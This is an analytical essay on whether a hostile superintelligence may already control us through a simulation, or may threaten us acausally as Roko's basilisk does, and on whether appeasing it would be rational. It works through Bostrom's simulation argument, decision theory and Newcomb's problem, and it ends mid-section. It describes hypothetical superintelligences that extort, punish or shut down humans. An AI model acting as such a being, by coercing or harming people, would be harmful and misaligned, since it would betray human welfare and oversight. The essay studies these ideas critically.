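# Does a Hostile Superintelligence Already Exist, and Should We Appease It? The Simulation and Acausal Arguments

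## What the claim says and the ideas it uses

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task. In this report, the word always means an artificial one. Most people who write about superintelligence assume it lies in the future, and ask how to build it safely or whether to build it at all. A smaller number consider how one might threaten us already. Some argue that a superintelligence already has us in its power, because our world is a computer simulation and it runs the computer. Others have worked out how a superintelligence that nobody has built yet might threaten people now, just because they can try to foresee what it would do. Both arguments seem to imply, though not everyone who sets them out draws this conclusion, that it would be prudent to appease the superintelligence, which means doing what it wants, at some sacrifice to ourselves,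 to avoid its punishment or gain its favour.

At least one paper applies the idea literally. In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation* (2025), Miller and Turchin wrote to the machine they think runs our world and asked it to keep the simulation running.

### The five steps

The case for appeasement has five steps:

1. A superintelligence with power over us exists, or will exist.
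2. It attends to what we do.
3. It will punish or reward us accordingly.
4. We can tell what it wants.
5. Complying is worth the cost.

The conclusion needs all five. The first does not imply the last, since a powerful enough being might not be watching, and each of the others could fail on its own.

An exchange between two philosophers shows how the second step fails. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz argued that if David Chalmers's reasoning about a coming explosion of machine intelligence were right, the explosion would already have happened, and our simulators would probably destroy us before we grew capable enough to threaten them. Prinz then criticised that reasoning. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity* that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulated universes at once, leave them unattended, and gather the statistics at the end. If so, most simulated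 people live under a superintelligence that never looks at them individually and would not notice their good behaviour.

The third step fails if a superintelligence watches closely but does nothing about what it sees, as an astronomer watches a star. The fourth is harder to establish than it looks, because we can't infer what a being likes from its power or attention. Philosophers of religion discuss a "perverse master", a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* attributes to Michael Martin. Somebody who can't tell a perverse master from an ordinary one doesn't know whether obedience makes things better or worse. A person could also accept the first four steps and still reject the fifth, because the demand asks too much or because giving in to threats invites more of them.

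### Two routes to the first step

In the simulation version of the claim, a superintelligence is running our world today. This version usually starts from Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, which sets out three possibilities, one of which is that almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. If a superintelligence does run the simulation, it has ordinary causal power over us. It could delete us, rewrite our surroundings or make us suffer, just as a programmer can alter a running program. This version therefore needs no unusual theory of rational choice. The doubts are about whether such a being exists and what, if anything, it would want us to do.

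On the acausal route, the superintelligence does not exist yet. Once built, it could harm anyone still alive, but it could not send anything back to the present, so it can influence our conduct today only through our predictions of it. An acausal threat is one that works only in this way, with no signal or physical influence between the parties. On this route, the first step is a forecast about technology. The third step is the awkward one, because by the time the superintelligence could punish anyone, the conduct it wanted to influence would be over.

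The routes also leave us with different options. People who foresee a dangerous machine can decline to build it, but people inside a simulation cannot arrange for their simulator never to have existed. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) points out that Roko, whose basilisk is the best-known acausal threat, concluded from his own argument that such a machine should not be built. Bensinger notes that press retellings turned the argument into a call for appeasement, and he traces the confusion to the fact that someone who asserts that P implies Q may be arguing for Q, or may be arguing against P because Q is unacceptable.

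### Hostile, indifferent and well-meaning agents

Whether appeasement could work depends on why a superintelligence is hostile. It either values our suffering or treats us as rivals. Appeasing one that values our suffering would do little, because it gains nothing by sparing us. A rival might be satisfied if we stayed weak. Prinz's simulators, who destroy their creations out of caution, are rivals of this kind.

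An indifferent superintelligence does not care about us either way. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, whose goal has nothing to do with human welfare. *Our Reality* (Miller and Turchin, 2025) proposes that an indifferent superintelligence runs our world as a simulation to learn what kinds of superintelligence evolved species tend to build, since it may meet such superintelligences as it expands through space. It allows suffering because it does not care whether we suffer. Our fate might still depend on our conduct, because the paper predicts that the simulation will end or reset once humans either lose control to an artificial superintelligence or ensure that they never create one. This satisfies the third step only weakly, since the machine would be ending a finished experiment, though the people inside it might call that a punishment.

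The remaining kind of superintelligence has broadly benevolent aims but is punitive. Roko's basilisk punishes those who foresaw it and did not help to create it, on the theory that the prospect of punishment would bring its benefits sooner. It is frightening in a different way from the paperclip maximizer, because it punishes people out of concern for human welfare.

### Expected utility

The fifth step weighs a cost against a chance, and the standard tool for that is expected utility. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an act A and two possible states of the world, S and T:

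EU(A) = P(S if A) × U(A and S) + P(T if A) × U(A and T)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not bother. His mistake is to treat the result as fixed when studying helps to determine it. Suppose, with invented figures, that passing has a utility of 100, studying reduces his utility by 10, and his chance of passing is 90% if he studies and 50% if he doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying has 0.5 × 100 = 50, so he should study.

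The same formula applies to threats. Suppose complying with a superintelligence would lose someone 10 units of value and being punished would lose them 1,000. Complying is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of punishment by more than one percentage point. Whether it does depends on the first four steps. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four hold at one in sixteen, or about 6%. That person should comply if doing so would be sure to avert the punishment. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance on the same assumption should put it at one in ten thousand, which is too low to justify complying.

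But nothing in the arithmetic limits the size of the punishment. If it rises from 1,000 to a billion, the second person should comply as well. Blaise Pascal argued that if God exists, the believer gains an infinite reward, and if not, the believer loses only something finite. By this reasoning, any chance that God exists, however small, is reason enough to believe or, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* (2008), at least to take steps towards believing.

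### Newcomb's problem

The formula doesn't specify what "the probability of S if A" means. This hardly matters in the student example, because studying both causes a pass and is evidence of one. It does matter when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause, and every threat on the acausal route is a case of this kind.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both. A predictor with a strong record has already predicted her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would take both.

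| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory is the rule that one should choose the act with the best effects, ignoring correlations the act does not cause. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because the predictor has already acted, and nothing she does now can change whether the million is there. If the chance that it is there is q, the opaque box alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and both boxes together are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. This argument has the same form as the lazy student's, but it works here because the theorist's choice doesn't affect whether the million is there.

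An agent who follows a logical decision theory (timeless, updateless or functional decision theory) chooses as if she were determining the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will almost certainly show 7336 too, although neither affects the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that two physical systems depend on the same function because both compute it. A good predictor in effect has a model of the agent's decision procedure, so when the agent asks what would follow if her procedure led her to take one box, she must suppose that the model took one box too.

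If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. On this way of counting, the two choices are worth the same at an accuracy of 50.05%, so a predictor slightly better than a coin flip would be enough to favour taking only the opaque box, provided that its small advantage came from modelling the agent's reasoning.

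That proviso separates logical decision theories from evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. Both recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem, but they differ in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer and a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist abstains, since smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares would smoke. The lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so the correlation between smoking and cancer is merely statistical and the agent may ignore it.

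### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The puzzle in Newcomb's problem can also arise without a predictor. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version that uses the sums from Newcomb's problem. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose the two players are exact copies of each other and so reason the same way.

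A causal decision theorist defects because her choice has no effect on her copy's, and defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does. Her copy reasons the same way, so they leave with $1,000 each. A follower of a logical decision theory recognizes that her copy will reach the same conclusion she does. Either both will cooperate or both will defect, so she cooperates, and each leaves with a million dollars.

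Exact copies are rare, and a human being is certainly not a copy of a superintelligence. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) therefore considers players whose decisions match only 80% of the time. With the sums above, cooperating is still better, since it would be worth 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000 on average, while defecting would be worth 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000 = $201,000. The functional decision theorist defects against a player who does not share her decision function, such as a causal decision theorist.

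Which theory is right remains in dispute. Both sides agree that people who take one box tend to end up richer, so more arithmetic won't settle it. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some grant that it would be rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but hold that taking one box is still a mistake when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what it expects a person to do, however they reason, and that anyone can take one box. They say that calling this choice irrational because causal decision theory forbids it assumes the point at issue.

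The dispute over decision theory hardly matters for the simulation route, because a being that can switch us off gives a causal decision theorist as much reason to worry as anyone else. It matters a great deal for the acausal route. If the future superintelligence follows causal decision theory, it will see that punishing people for what they did before it existed changes nothing, and anyone who can predict this can ignore the threat. If it follows a logical decision theory, it may treat its policy of punishing as something that earlier people's predictions depend on, much as one copy's choice goes with the other's. Such a policy might still not benefit the superintelligence, because the people it threatens may reason in the same way, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow functional decision theory resist extortion.

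## The argument that we may be living in a simulation

The simulation argument starts from an ordinary picture of the world: we are unsimulated humans, our computers keep improving, and our descendants may one day be able to simulate whole populations of conscious people. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that anyone who accepts this picture should also accept at least one of these propositions:

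1. Almost all civilizations at our level of development die out before they reach a posthuman stage, at which they would have the powerful simulation technology that physics seems to allow.
2. Almost no posthuman civilization runs a significant number of ancestor simulations, meaning simulations of its own history, or of variations on it, in enough detail that the people in them are conscious.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

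It is an argument for the list, not for the last item on it.

### The formula

Bostrom assumes that minds can run on computers, a view known as substrate independence. His argument requires only that a program would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in fine detail, for example down to the individual synapse.

The 2003 paper estimates that a brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, and that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second, so even on the highest estimate it could simulate that history in about a millionth of a second. The simulator would not have to compute the rest of the universe in full. As Bostrom (2025) explains in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, it could leave out very small or distant things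 until somebody looked, much as a computer game draws only what the player can see.

The fraction of people who live in simulations is then:

f_sim = (f_p × f_i × N) / (f_p × f_i × N + 1)

- f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.
- f_p is the fraction of civilizations at our level that reach a posthuman stage.
- f_i is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor simulations and able to do so.
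- N is the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those interested civilizations runs.

The 1 in the denominator stands for each civilization's own unsimulated history.

Suppose that one civilization in a hundred reaches the posthuman stage (f_p = 0.01), that one in ten of those is interested in running simulations (f_i = 0.1), and that each interested civilization runs a million of them (N = 1,000,000). The product of the three numbers is 1,000, and f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. If each runs only a hundred, the product is 0.1, and f_sim is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. So the argument works only if N is enormous, which is why Bostrom estimates computing power. With N at a million, the first or second proposition keeps f_sim below 1% only if f_p × f_i is below about one in a hundred million.

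In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) reported that the formula mistakenly treats every civilization as equally populous before the posthuman stage. In an invented example, one civilization has a trillion people and dies out, while another has 100 billion people, becomes posthuman and simulates its history ten times. The formula gives the fraction of people who are simulated as 5/6, or 83%, but the true fraction is one trillion out of 2.1 trillion, or 48%.

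Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first assumes that civilizations that never run many simulations are not astronomically more populous than those that do. They show that the argument still holds with a difference of up to a million times. If simulating civilizations typically had 100 billion people before becoming posthuman, the others would need more than 100 million billion each for the argument to fail, which would take about 100 million years at a steady population of 20 billion. The second repair compares only people at the same point in history. Every history that gets as far as computers contains exactly one person whose birth was the billionth closest to the making of the first one-megahertz processor. This is true however many people came before or after, so population size doesn't matter. Wehr (2017) reports errors in both repairs and argues that the corrected versions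 are much less impressive than the originals seemed.

### How likely is the third proposition?

Someone who thinks that civilizations nearly always destroy themselves can accept Bostrom's argument and conclude that she probably lives in base reality, the world that is not simulated. Thomas says explicitly in *Simulation expectation* that Bostrom's argument is not an argument that we are simulated, and Bostrom agrees. He sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the three propositions, so he gives each some weight and the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability". He usually doesn't give a figure, partly because it could suggest false precision, but Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites an estimate of about 20% that Bostrom gave in 2005. People often tell Bostrom that one of the three propositions is obviously true, but they disagree about which, and he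 suspects that many of them are overconfident.

The astronomer David Kipping put the probability that we are simulated at just under one half. He merged Bostrom's first two propositions into a single hypothesis, that nobody runs such simulations, and gave it the same odds as the hypothesis that somebody does. If nobody does, we are not simulated, and if somebody does, we probably are but might still be in the one real world. With a million simulated worlds to one real one, the chance that we are simulated is 0.5 × 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 49.99995%. This result depends almost entirely on the even odds he started with. Giving each of Bostrom's three propositions a probability of one third would yield about 33% from the same evidence.

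New evidence could change these probabilities. Bostrom says that if humanity came close to technological maturity without meeting any great danger, the first proposition would become less likely and the other two more likely.

### From "most people" to "probably me"

Even if f_sim is 99.9%, I need a further principle to conclude that I am probably simulated, which Bostrom calls the bland indifference principle. According to this principle, if a fraction x of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and I have no information about whether I am one of them, then my credence that I am should also be x.

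The 2003 paper supports this with an example from genetics. Suppose that some percentage of the population carries a certain DNA sequence that has no noticeable effect. Someone who has not been tested should take that percentage as the chance that she carries it, even though she differs from everyone else in countless other ways. Bostrom also argues that if everyone in the simulations and in the real world guessed that they were unsimulated, almost all of them would be wrong.

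This principle covers only how people should divide their credence within a world once they know what it contains, not how likely a world full of simulations was to begin with. Two broader rules for self-locating belief (belief about which of several similar observers one is) affect how likely people should think such a world is, and they conflict.

Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she were a random pick from all the observers in some suitable group, called her reference class. Bostrom illustrates this with two urns in Preposterous Universe's *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*. One urn holds ten numbered balls and the other holds a million. Somebody picks an urn by tossing a coin, and you draw ball number seven. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so you should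 be about 99.999% sure that you have the small one. The Doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to people, with order of birth in place of the numbers on the balls. On this argument, our fairly early place in human history is evidence that not many more people will ever live.

Under the self-indication assumption, a person should treat her own existence as evidence that many observers exist. Suppose a coin toss decides how many people will wake in numbered, otherwise identical rooms, with one person for heads and ten for tails. When you wake, before you see your room number, self-sampling makes heads 50% likely. Self-indication makes tails ten times as likely as heads, or 91%, because tails creates ten times as many people who could be you. You then learn that you are in room 1. Under self-sampling, heads is now 91% likely, by the same reasoning as with the urns. Under self-indication,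 the probability of heads rises back to 50%, which is why people who dislike the Doomsday argument often find this assumption attractive.

The choice between self-sampling and self-indication can greatly change the chance that someone is simulated. A person might give a 1% chance to a world with 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and 99% to a world with the same number of unsimulated people and no simulated ones. If she uses self-sampling, and her reference class is people with experiences like hers, her chance of being simulated is just under 1%. If she uses self-indication, she multiplies the odds of the world with simulations by 1,001, and her chance of being simulated rises to about 91%. The same step would raise Kipping's estimate from one half to near certainty. Critics of self-indication object that it would let a philosopher settle questions of cosmology without any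 observations, by favouring whichever theory has more observers in it. Bostrom's argument does not need self-indication, and without it his three propositions can remain about equally likely.

All these calculations also assume that the numbers of people are finite. In an infinite universe, the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is undefined, so Bostrom proposes using densities instead. He would draw a sphere around the computer that runs our simulation, count the observers inside, and find the value that the simulated fraction approaches as the sphere grows.

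### Weatherson's objection

In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson argues against the indifference principle using the example of Rat, a perfectly rational woman. She knows that more than 90% of human-like beings are simulated. One evening she stubs her toe while listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument. She is confident that nobody else has ever had an experience quite like it.

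Weatherson then invents a category, "sumans", made up of unsimulated humans who have had that experience and simulated people who haven't. Since almost nobody has had it, nearly all simulated people are sumans, and so more than 85% of human-like beings are sumans. Rat does not know whether she is one. If she applies indifference to both categories, she should be over 90% sure that she is simulated and over 85% sure that she is a suman, and therefore over 75% sure that she is both. But a simulated suman is by definition someone who has not had the experience, so Rat should be less than 25% sure that she stubbed her toe in that way, which is absurd because she remembers it.

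Rat obviously shouldn't apply indifference to being a suman, but it is hard to say why she should still apply it to being simulated. A defender of Bostrom will say that her sore toe is evidence about whether she is a suman but not about whether she is simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki's second repair includes a condition of this sort, that extra details about oneself matter only if there are empirical grounds for thinking that most people with those details are unsimulated. They know of no such grounds. Weatherson grants that we have no reason to think Rat's evidence favours her being human, but he thinks this reply confuses that with having a reason to think it doesn't. We know the odds when we draw a ball from an urn of known contents, but there may be nobody who knows them in Rat's situation.

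He also suggests that simulated and unsimulated people might have different evidence even when their experiences feel the same. On an externalist view, what a person perceives is part of her evidence, so someone who sees a dagger has better evidence than someone who sees a simulated one, even though neither can tell which she is. Weatherson concludes only that Rat may be confident that she is human, not that she must be.

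Bostrom replied to Weatherson in 2005, and repeats in the FAQ, that this objection treats the argument as a variety of ordinary scepticism. A sceptic asks us to prove that we are not brains in vats, whereas Bostrom lets us start with high confidence in our usual beliefs and then draws on those beliefs for a particular reason to revise them. He also appeals to the limiting case, in a response that Schwitzgebel (2011) published as *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*. If everybody were simulated, each of us could deduce that we were. It would be strange to stay confident of being human if 99.9999% of people were simulated and give up that confidence only at 100%. An externalist can answer that someone who really sees her hands has evidence that the figure isn't 100%, so the limiting case never arises for her. But this will not help anyone who wants to know whether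 she has that evidence. The indifference principle is plausible in simple cases such as the DNA example, but nobody has shown that our case is simple in the same way.

### Evidence from a world that may not be real

The estimate of what computers can do comes from physics, which we learned by observing a world that may be simulated. In *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, Birch objects that Bostrom, without good reason, trusts our evidence about the physical limits of computation while doubting our evidence that we have human bodies.

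Bostrom replies that at least one of the three propositions is true whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are in one, the third proposition is true. Otherwise, our evidence about computers describes the real world, and the original argument still applies.

The second half of this argument has a gap. Once we have supposed that we are not in a simulation, we can't use the number of simulated people to conclude that we are probably in one. Rat could believe that the future holds trillions of simulated people and that she is not among them, and dividing the possibilities does not show that she is wrong. Her peculiar evening strengthens her position, because future historians who simulate our century will get most of the details wrong. If her ordinary picture of the world is accurate, the only person who ever stubs a toe in exactly those circumstances is unsimulated, so she can conclude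 that she is that person.

A better version of the argument drops the claim that Rat cannot locate herself in her own picture of the world, and instead compares that picture with others that have the same structure. In hers, an unsimulated Rat has that evening, and her descendants simulate other people's evenings. In another, somebody else is unsimulated, and that person's descendants happen to simulate Rat's evening. Her sore toe is consistent with both pictures. Before she looked at any evidence, she had no strong reason to think one much likelier than the other. Since each such world has far more simulated places for her evening than unsimulated ones, she should take seriously the possibility that her evening was simulated.

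This version survives Rat's objection, but it depends on a judgment about which imagined worlds are similar enough to the ordinary one to deserve a comparable share of belief, and there is no agreed test for that. A rule that admits worlds with simulators may also admit many others, since anybody can describe a world that contains an enormous number of copies of your present experience.

### Would anybody run that many?

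Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, does not take the simulation hypothesis seriously, mostly for reasons that concern the second proposition and the assumption about minds. He says the argument is supposed to work from our own picture of the world, so it is much weaker whenever somebody fills a gap in it with "who knows why they'd do it?" He doubts that anyone would want huge numbers of simulations as complete as our world seems to be, because researchers could use much smaller ones and running such simulations for recreation would be rather sadistic.

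Godfrey-Smith also doubts that a computer could be conscious as we are. Chalmers's argument starts from a perfect simulation of a brain, which Godfrey-Smith considers unlikely because brains depend on fine details of timing and on slow electrical waves that spread across many cells and affect which of them fire. Software might calculate the values of such a wave without containing anything that behaves like one. If consciousness requires the physical process, conscious simulated people would need special hardware, and making trillions of them would no longer be practical.

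Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers that simulators would have the same motives people already have for running simulations, such as science, engineering and prediction. A simulated brain only needs to be humanlike, not a perfect copy of anyone's, and real brains are too noisy to depend on perfect timing. He thinks the parts of a computer affect one another, and can reproduce the pattern of the brain's electrical waves as well as represent it. He admits that the biological view of consciousness might be right. But suppose there is only a 10% chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible and a 10% chance that unsimulated beings will create many of them. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated, and he considers that enough to take the hypothesis seriously.

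*Simulation Scenarios* (Godfrey-Smith, 2024) accepts one of those numbers and rejects the other. Godfrey-Smith would give 10% to the possibility of roughly humanlike conscious simulations. But he calls it "extremely unlikely", well below 1%, that anyone would find it feasible to create many billions of them, down to their hot showers and skateboard crashes, and would also bother to do it.

By the end of the exchange, the dispute is only about the size of one number, which depends on the psychology and resources of beings nobody has observed. Chalmers puts the chance that we are simulated at 25% or more. Whether the chance is 1% or 25% matters for appeasement, because in the earlier example complying was worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of punishment by more than one percentage point. If the chance that we are simulated is 1%, complying can't achieve that reduction, even if the simulator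 is certain to be watching. At 25% it could, depending on how likely the simulator is to be watching.

Godfrey-Smith and Chalmers disagree about how much someone who suspects she is simulated can still believe. Godfrey-Smith thinks that people who suspect hidden controllers aren't justified in trusting their memories, or their guesses about what the controllers want. Chalmers holds that tables, chairs and the past are real in a simulation, though made of something unexpected, so most of our beliefs would still be true. This is a fair defence of beliefs about things like tables, but a weaker one of beliefs about the simulator's motives, because even a faithful simulation need not contain any information about them.

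### Energy and undecidability

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that simulating our universe would take an impossible amount of energy. Bostrom answers that Vazza assumes a complete simulation, when a simulator only has to produce convincing appearances and could later edit the memory of anyone who noticed a fault. This answer is somewhat incomplete, because Vazza also considered a low-resolution simulation of the Earth alone and found that it too would need astronomical power. They disagree about whether the simulator must compute the physics that our instruments record or can invent plausible readings.

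Inventing the readings may take more computation than it seems. Chalmers, discussing a proposal to simulate a single city, asks where a New Yorker's detailed memories of a trip to San Francisco would come from if San Francisco did not exist. The simulator would have to model San Francisco and the people she talked to there, and before long it would be simulating most of the Earth. That is still far less work than simulating every atom of the Earth, so Bostrom's estimate could still be right, but nobody knows how much detail a simulator could safely leave out.

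Mir Faizal and co-authors argued differently in 2025 that no computer could simulate the universe, because some truths about physics are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle them. Even if they are right, this has little bearing on ancestor simulations, because finitely many people make finitely many observations, and for any finite record of observations there is a program that would print it.

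Both objections rely on physics as we know it, and a simulator might live under different laws. Vazza accepts this, and claims only to rule out a simulator whose universe shares the properties of ours. Bostrom likewise allows that the physics of base reality might permit much more powerful computers, though he expects that even there simplified simulations would greatly outnumber complete ones. But appealing to unknown physics weakens Bostrom's argument, because he expects vast numbers of simulations on the grounds that our own physics seems to allow them. If convincing simulations proved impractical under laws like ours, our descendants would not run them, N would be close to zero, and the formula would give us no reason to think that we live in one. A simulator with other laws would still be possible, as Descartes' deceiving demon is, but we could not use our measurements to estimate how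 many simulations to expect from it.

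## The case that a hostile superintelligence already runs our world

Bostrom's argument leaves open who would run the simulations. He was thinking of our descendants, who might be kind, curious or bored. Anyone who proposes a hostile superintelligence instead has to explain why it would simulate us and why it would then harm us. Prinz imagined simulators who are afraid of rivals. *Our Reality* describes simulators who use us to gather intelligence about rivals elsewhere.

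### Prinz's challenge to Chalmers

In 2012 Prinz responded to Chalmers's argument for a coming singularity, or explosion of machine intelligence. Chalmers had argued that people will build AI as intelligent as themselves within centuries, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and that a few more decades will bring AI as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters", meaning such things as catastrophes, resource shortages or a decision not to continue.

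Prinz objected that Chalmers's argument proves too much. If intelligence reliably leads to superintelligence, then by induction somebody has probably built one already, and we are probably among its simulations. If our simulators would destroy us before we could threaten them, Chalmers's argument implies one of his own defeaters, a catastrophe that happens before we build a superintelligence.

Prinz meant this to embarrass Chalmers, whose reasoning he thought faulty, and did not ask anyone to believe it. He also suggested that we might destroy ourselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons. But anyone who is confident that we will build a superintelligence should still explain why nobody else has. One possible answer, which Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised in the same symposium, is that evolution has produced intelligence only a handful of times in the universe. Even then, a single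 earlier civilization could fill the universe with simulations.

Chalmers found Bostrom's argument fairly congenial but resisted its last step, in which the simulators destroy us. He expected most simulations to run unobserved, and he thought superintelligent beings could prevent leakage, the escape of anything harmful from the simulation into the world outside. The danger of leakage is greatest when somebody is observing a simulation, so simulators who leave their simulations alone, behind good barriers, have little reason to fear what develops inside. Chalmers added that he was content with his original conclusion, which covers only what will happen if no catastrophe intervenes.

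This removes Prinz's motive for killing us but doesn't make us safe. Chalmers's simulators collect their statistics when the simulation ends, and it ends however the people inside behave. A simulation could also stop early without an observer, because its programmer could include a rule that halts it once anything inside becomes too capable.

We also can't be sure that most simulations would run unobserved. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues that we needn't worry about being shut down for discovering that we are simulated, but that the simulators are probably monitoring us anyway. Chalmers infers the habits of superintelligent beings from what researchers do with simulations today. This is weak evidence, though Prinz had no better evidence for what such beings would fear.

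### A simulation for forecasting rivals

The paperclip maximizer in *Our Reality* wants to know in advance what rival superintelligences value. This affects how much of its resources it should put into weapons, and superintelligences that can infer each other's values might trade or avoid a war before they meet. There are too many possible superintelligences to study one by one. Evolved minds vary much less, so the machine simulates many evolved species up to the point where each builds its superintelligence, and counts the results.

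A machine with the resources of thousands of galaxies could run a great many of these simulations. It would still conserve resources, so most of the cosmos and of human history may be fake, and many apparent people may not be conscious. It would also avoid simulating the finished superintelligence, which might do harm outside the simulation and which other superintelligences might see as a provocation. Prinz also describes a fear of rivals, but here the simulator has planned the experiment around it.

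According to the post, this hypothesis explains many facts. We live just before the arrival of superintelligence because that is the period worth simulating. We have met no aliens because a species is only worth simulating if aliens do not constrain what it builds. We live early in the history of the universe because the earliest paperclip maximizers will occupy the most space and are therefore the most important to forecast. We are racing to build a dangerous machine because superintelligences that share their makers' goals vary less than those that don't, so the simulator needs to sample only a few wise species but many reckless ones. History has loose ends and genocides, as we would expect if the simulation is meant to collect data rather than entertain. Most of us also have dull lives (the post makes exceptions for Sam Altman and Elon Musk), which suggests that nobody is replaying the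 past as a game, since a player would rather be a king than a peasant.

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it would have been less likely were the hypothesis false, and several of these fail that test. The post cites the complexity of the world as evidence, because an accurate model needs it, and also the simplicity of physical law, because it saves computation. It admits that these two points are in tension. It also says the hypothesis explains why we are human rather than, for example, conscious whales with no influence over AI. But whales do not ask this question, so whoever asks it will be human whether or not the hypothesis is true.

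The post also describes it as odd that its authors, and probably its readers, are among the few people fascinated by superintelligence. Turchin had already warned about this kind of reasoning, with Batin and other colleagues, in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019). That paper notes that people tend to overrate how special their position is, and says that a person should compare herself only with others who could have asked the same question. Perhaps a thousand people were working on risks to humanity's survival, and many of them also thought about simulations. Being one of them is surprising only if far more people thought about simulations than worked on these risks.

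### Four premises

According to *Our Reality*, the conclusion follows from four claims:

1. We are likely to create a paperclip maximizer.
2. Humans are fairly typical of species with advanced technology, so such machines arise often.
3. A paperclip maximizer will spend significant resources on working out what other superintelligences it will meet, because this helps with almost any goal.
4. We are most likely to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most conscious observers like us.

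Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four hold at about 24%, which is still remarkably high for such a strange idea. But the second claim does not fit well with the post's explanation of our recklessness. If the simulator chooses reckless species more often than wise ones, our recklessness is evidence about its choices, and we can't infer from it that most unsimulated species behave as we do. The hypothesis can survive this, because one paperclip maximizer with thousands of galaxies could run all the simulations it needs. But we can't use our own behaviour to show that such machines are common.

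The post describes its predictions as falsifiable. It predicts that the simulation will end or reset once we lose control to a superintelligence or ensure that we never build one, and says it might also end once we guarantee that we will build only one particular kind. If either of the first two happened and life carried on, that would count against the hypothesis, but if the simulation ended, nobody inside would be left to confirm the prediction. The post also predicts glitches that people may notice but that won't affect what kind of superintelligence we build. A friend at OpenAI should therefore be less likely to notice or accept a real glitch than a friend at the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Somebody could check this in principle, but people would report glitches even in a world that had none.

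*Our Reality* also lists eight ways it might be wrong. Three would remove the simulator's motive. Game theory might make all superintelligences predictable to one another, a direct estimate of what evolved species build might take less computation than a simulation, or the machine might calculate that in a thinly populated, expanding universe it will never meet anyone. Three others affect the fourth premise. Simulations that use little computation might contain no conscious observers, other simulators might have created far more people like us for other reasons, and in an infinite universe it may be impossible to say which kind of observer is most common. The last two are that we are not in a simulation and that we are not going to create a paperclip maximizer.

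### Cheap models and well-meaning forecasters

A commenter on the post argued that simulating the whole Earth, butterflies included, would be wasteful if the aim were only to learn what kind of AI humans build. Engineers do not simulate an aeroplane molecule by molecule, and the same resources could run far more simulations if each were simplified, perhaps with nobody conscious in them.

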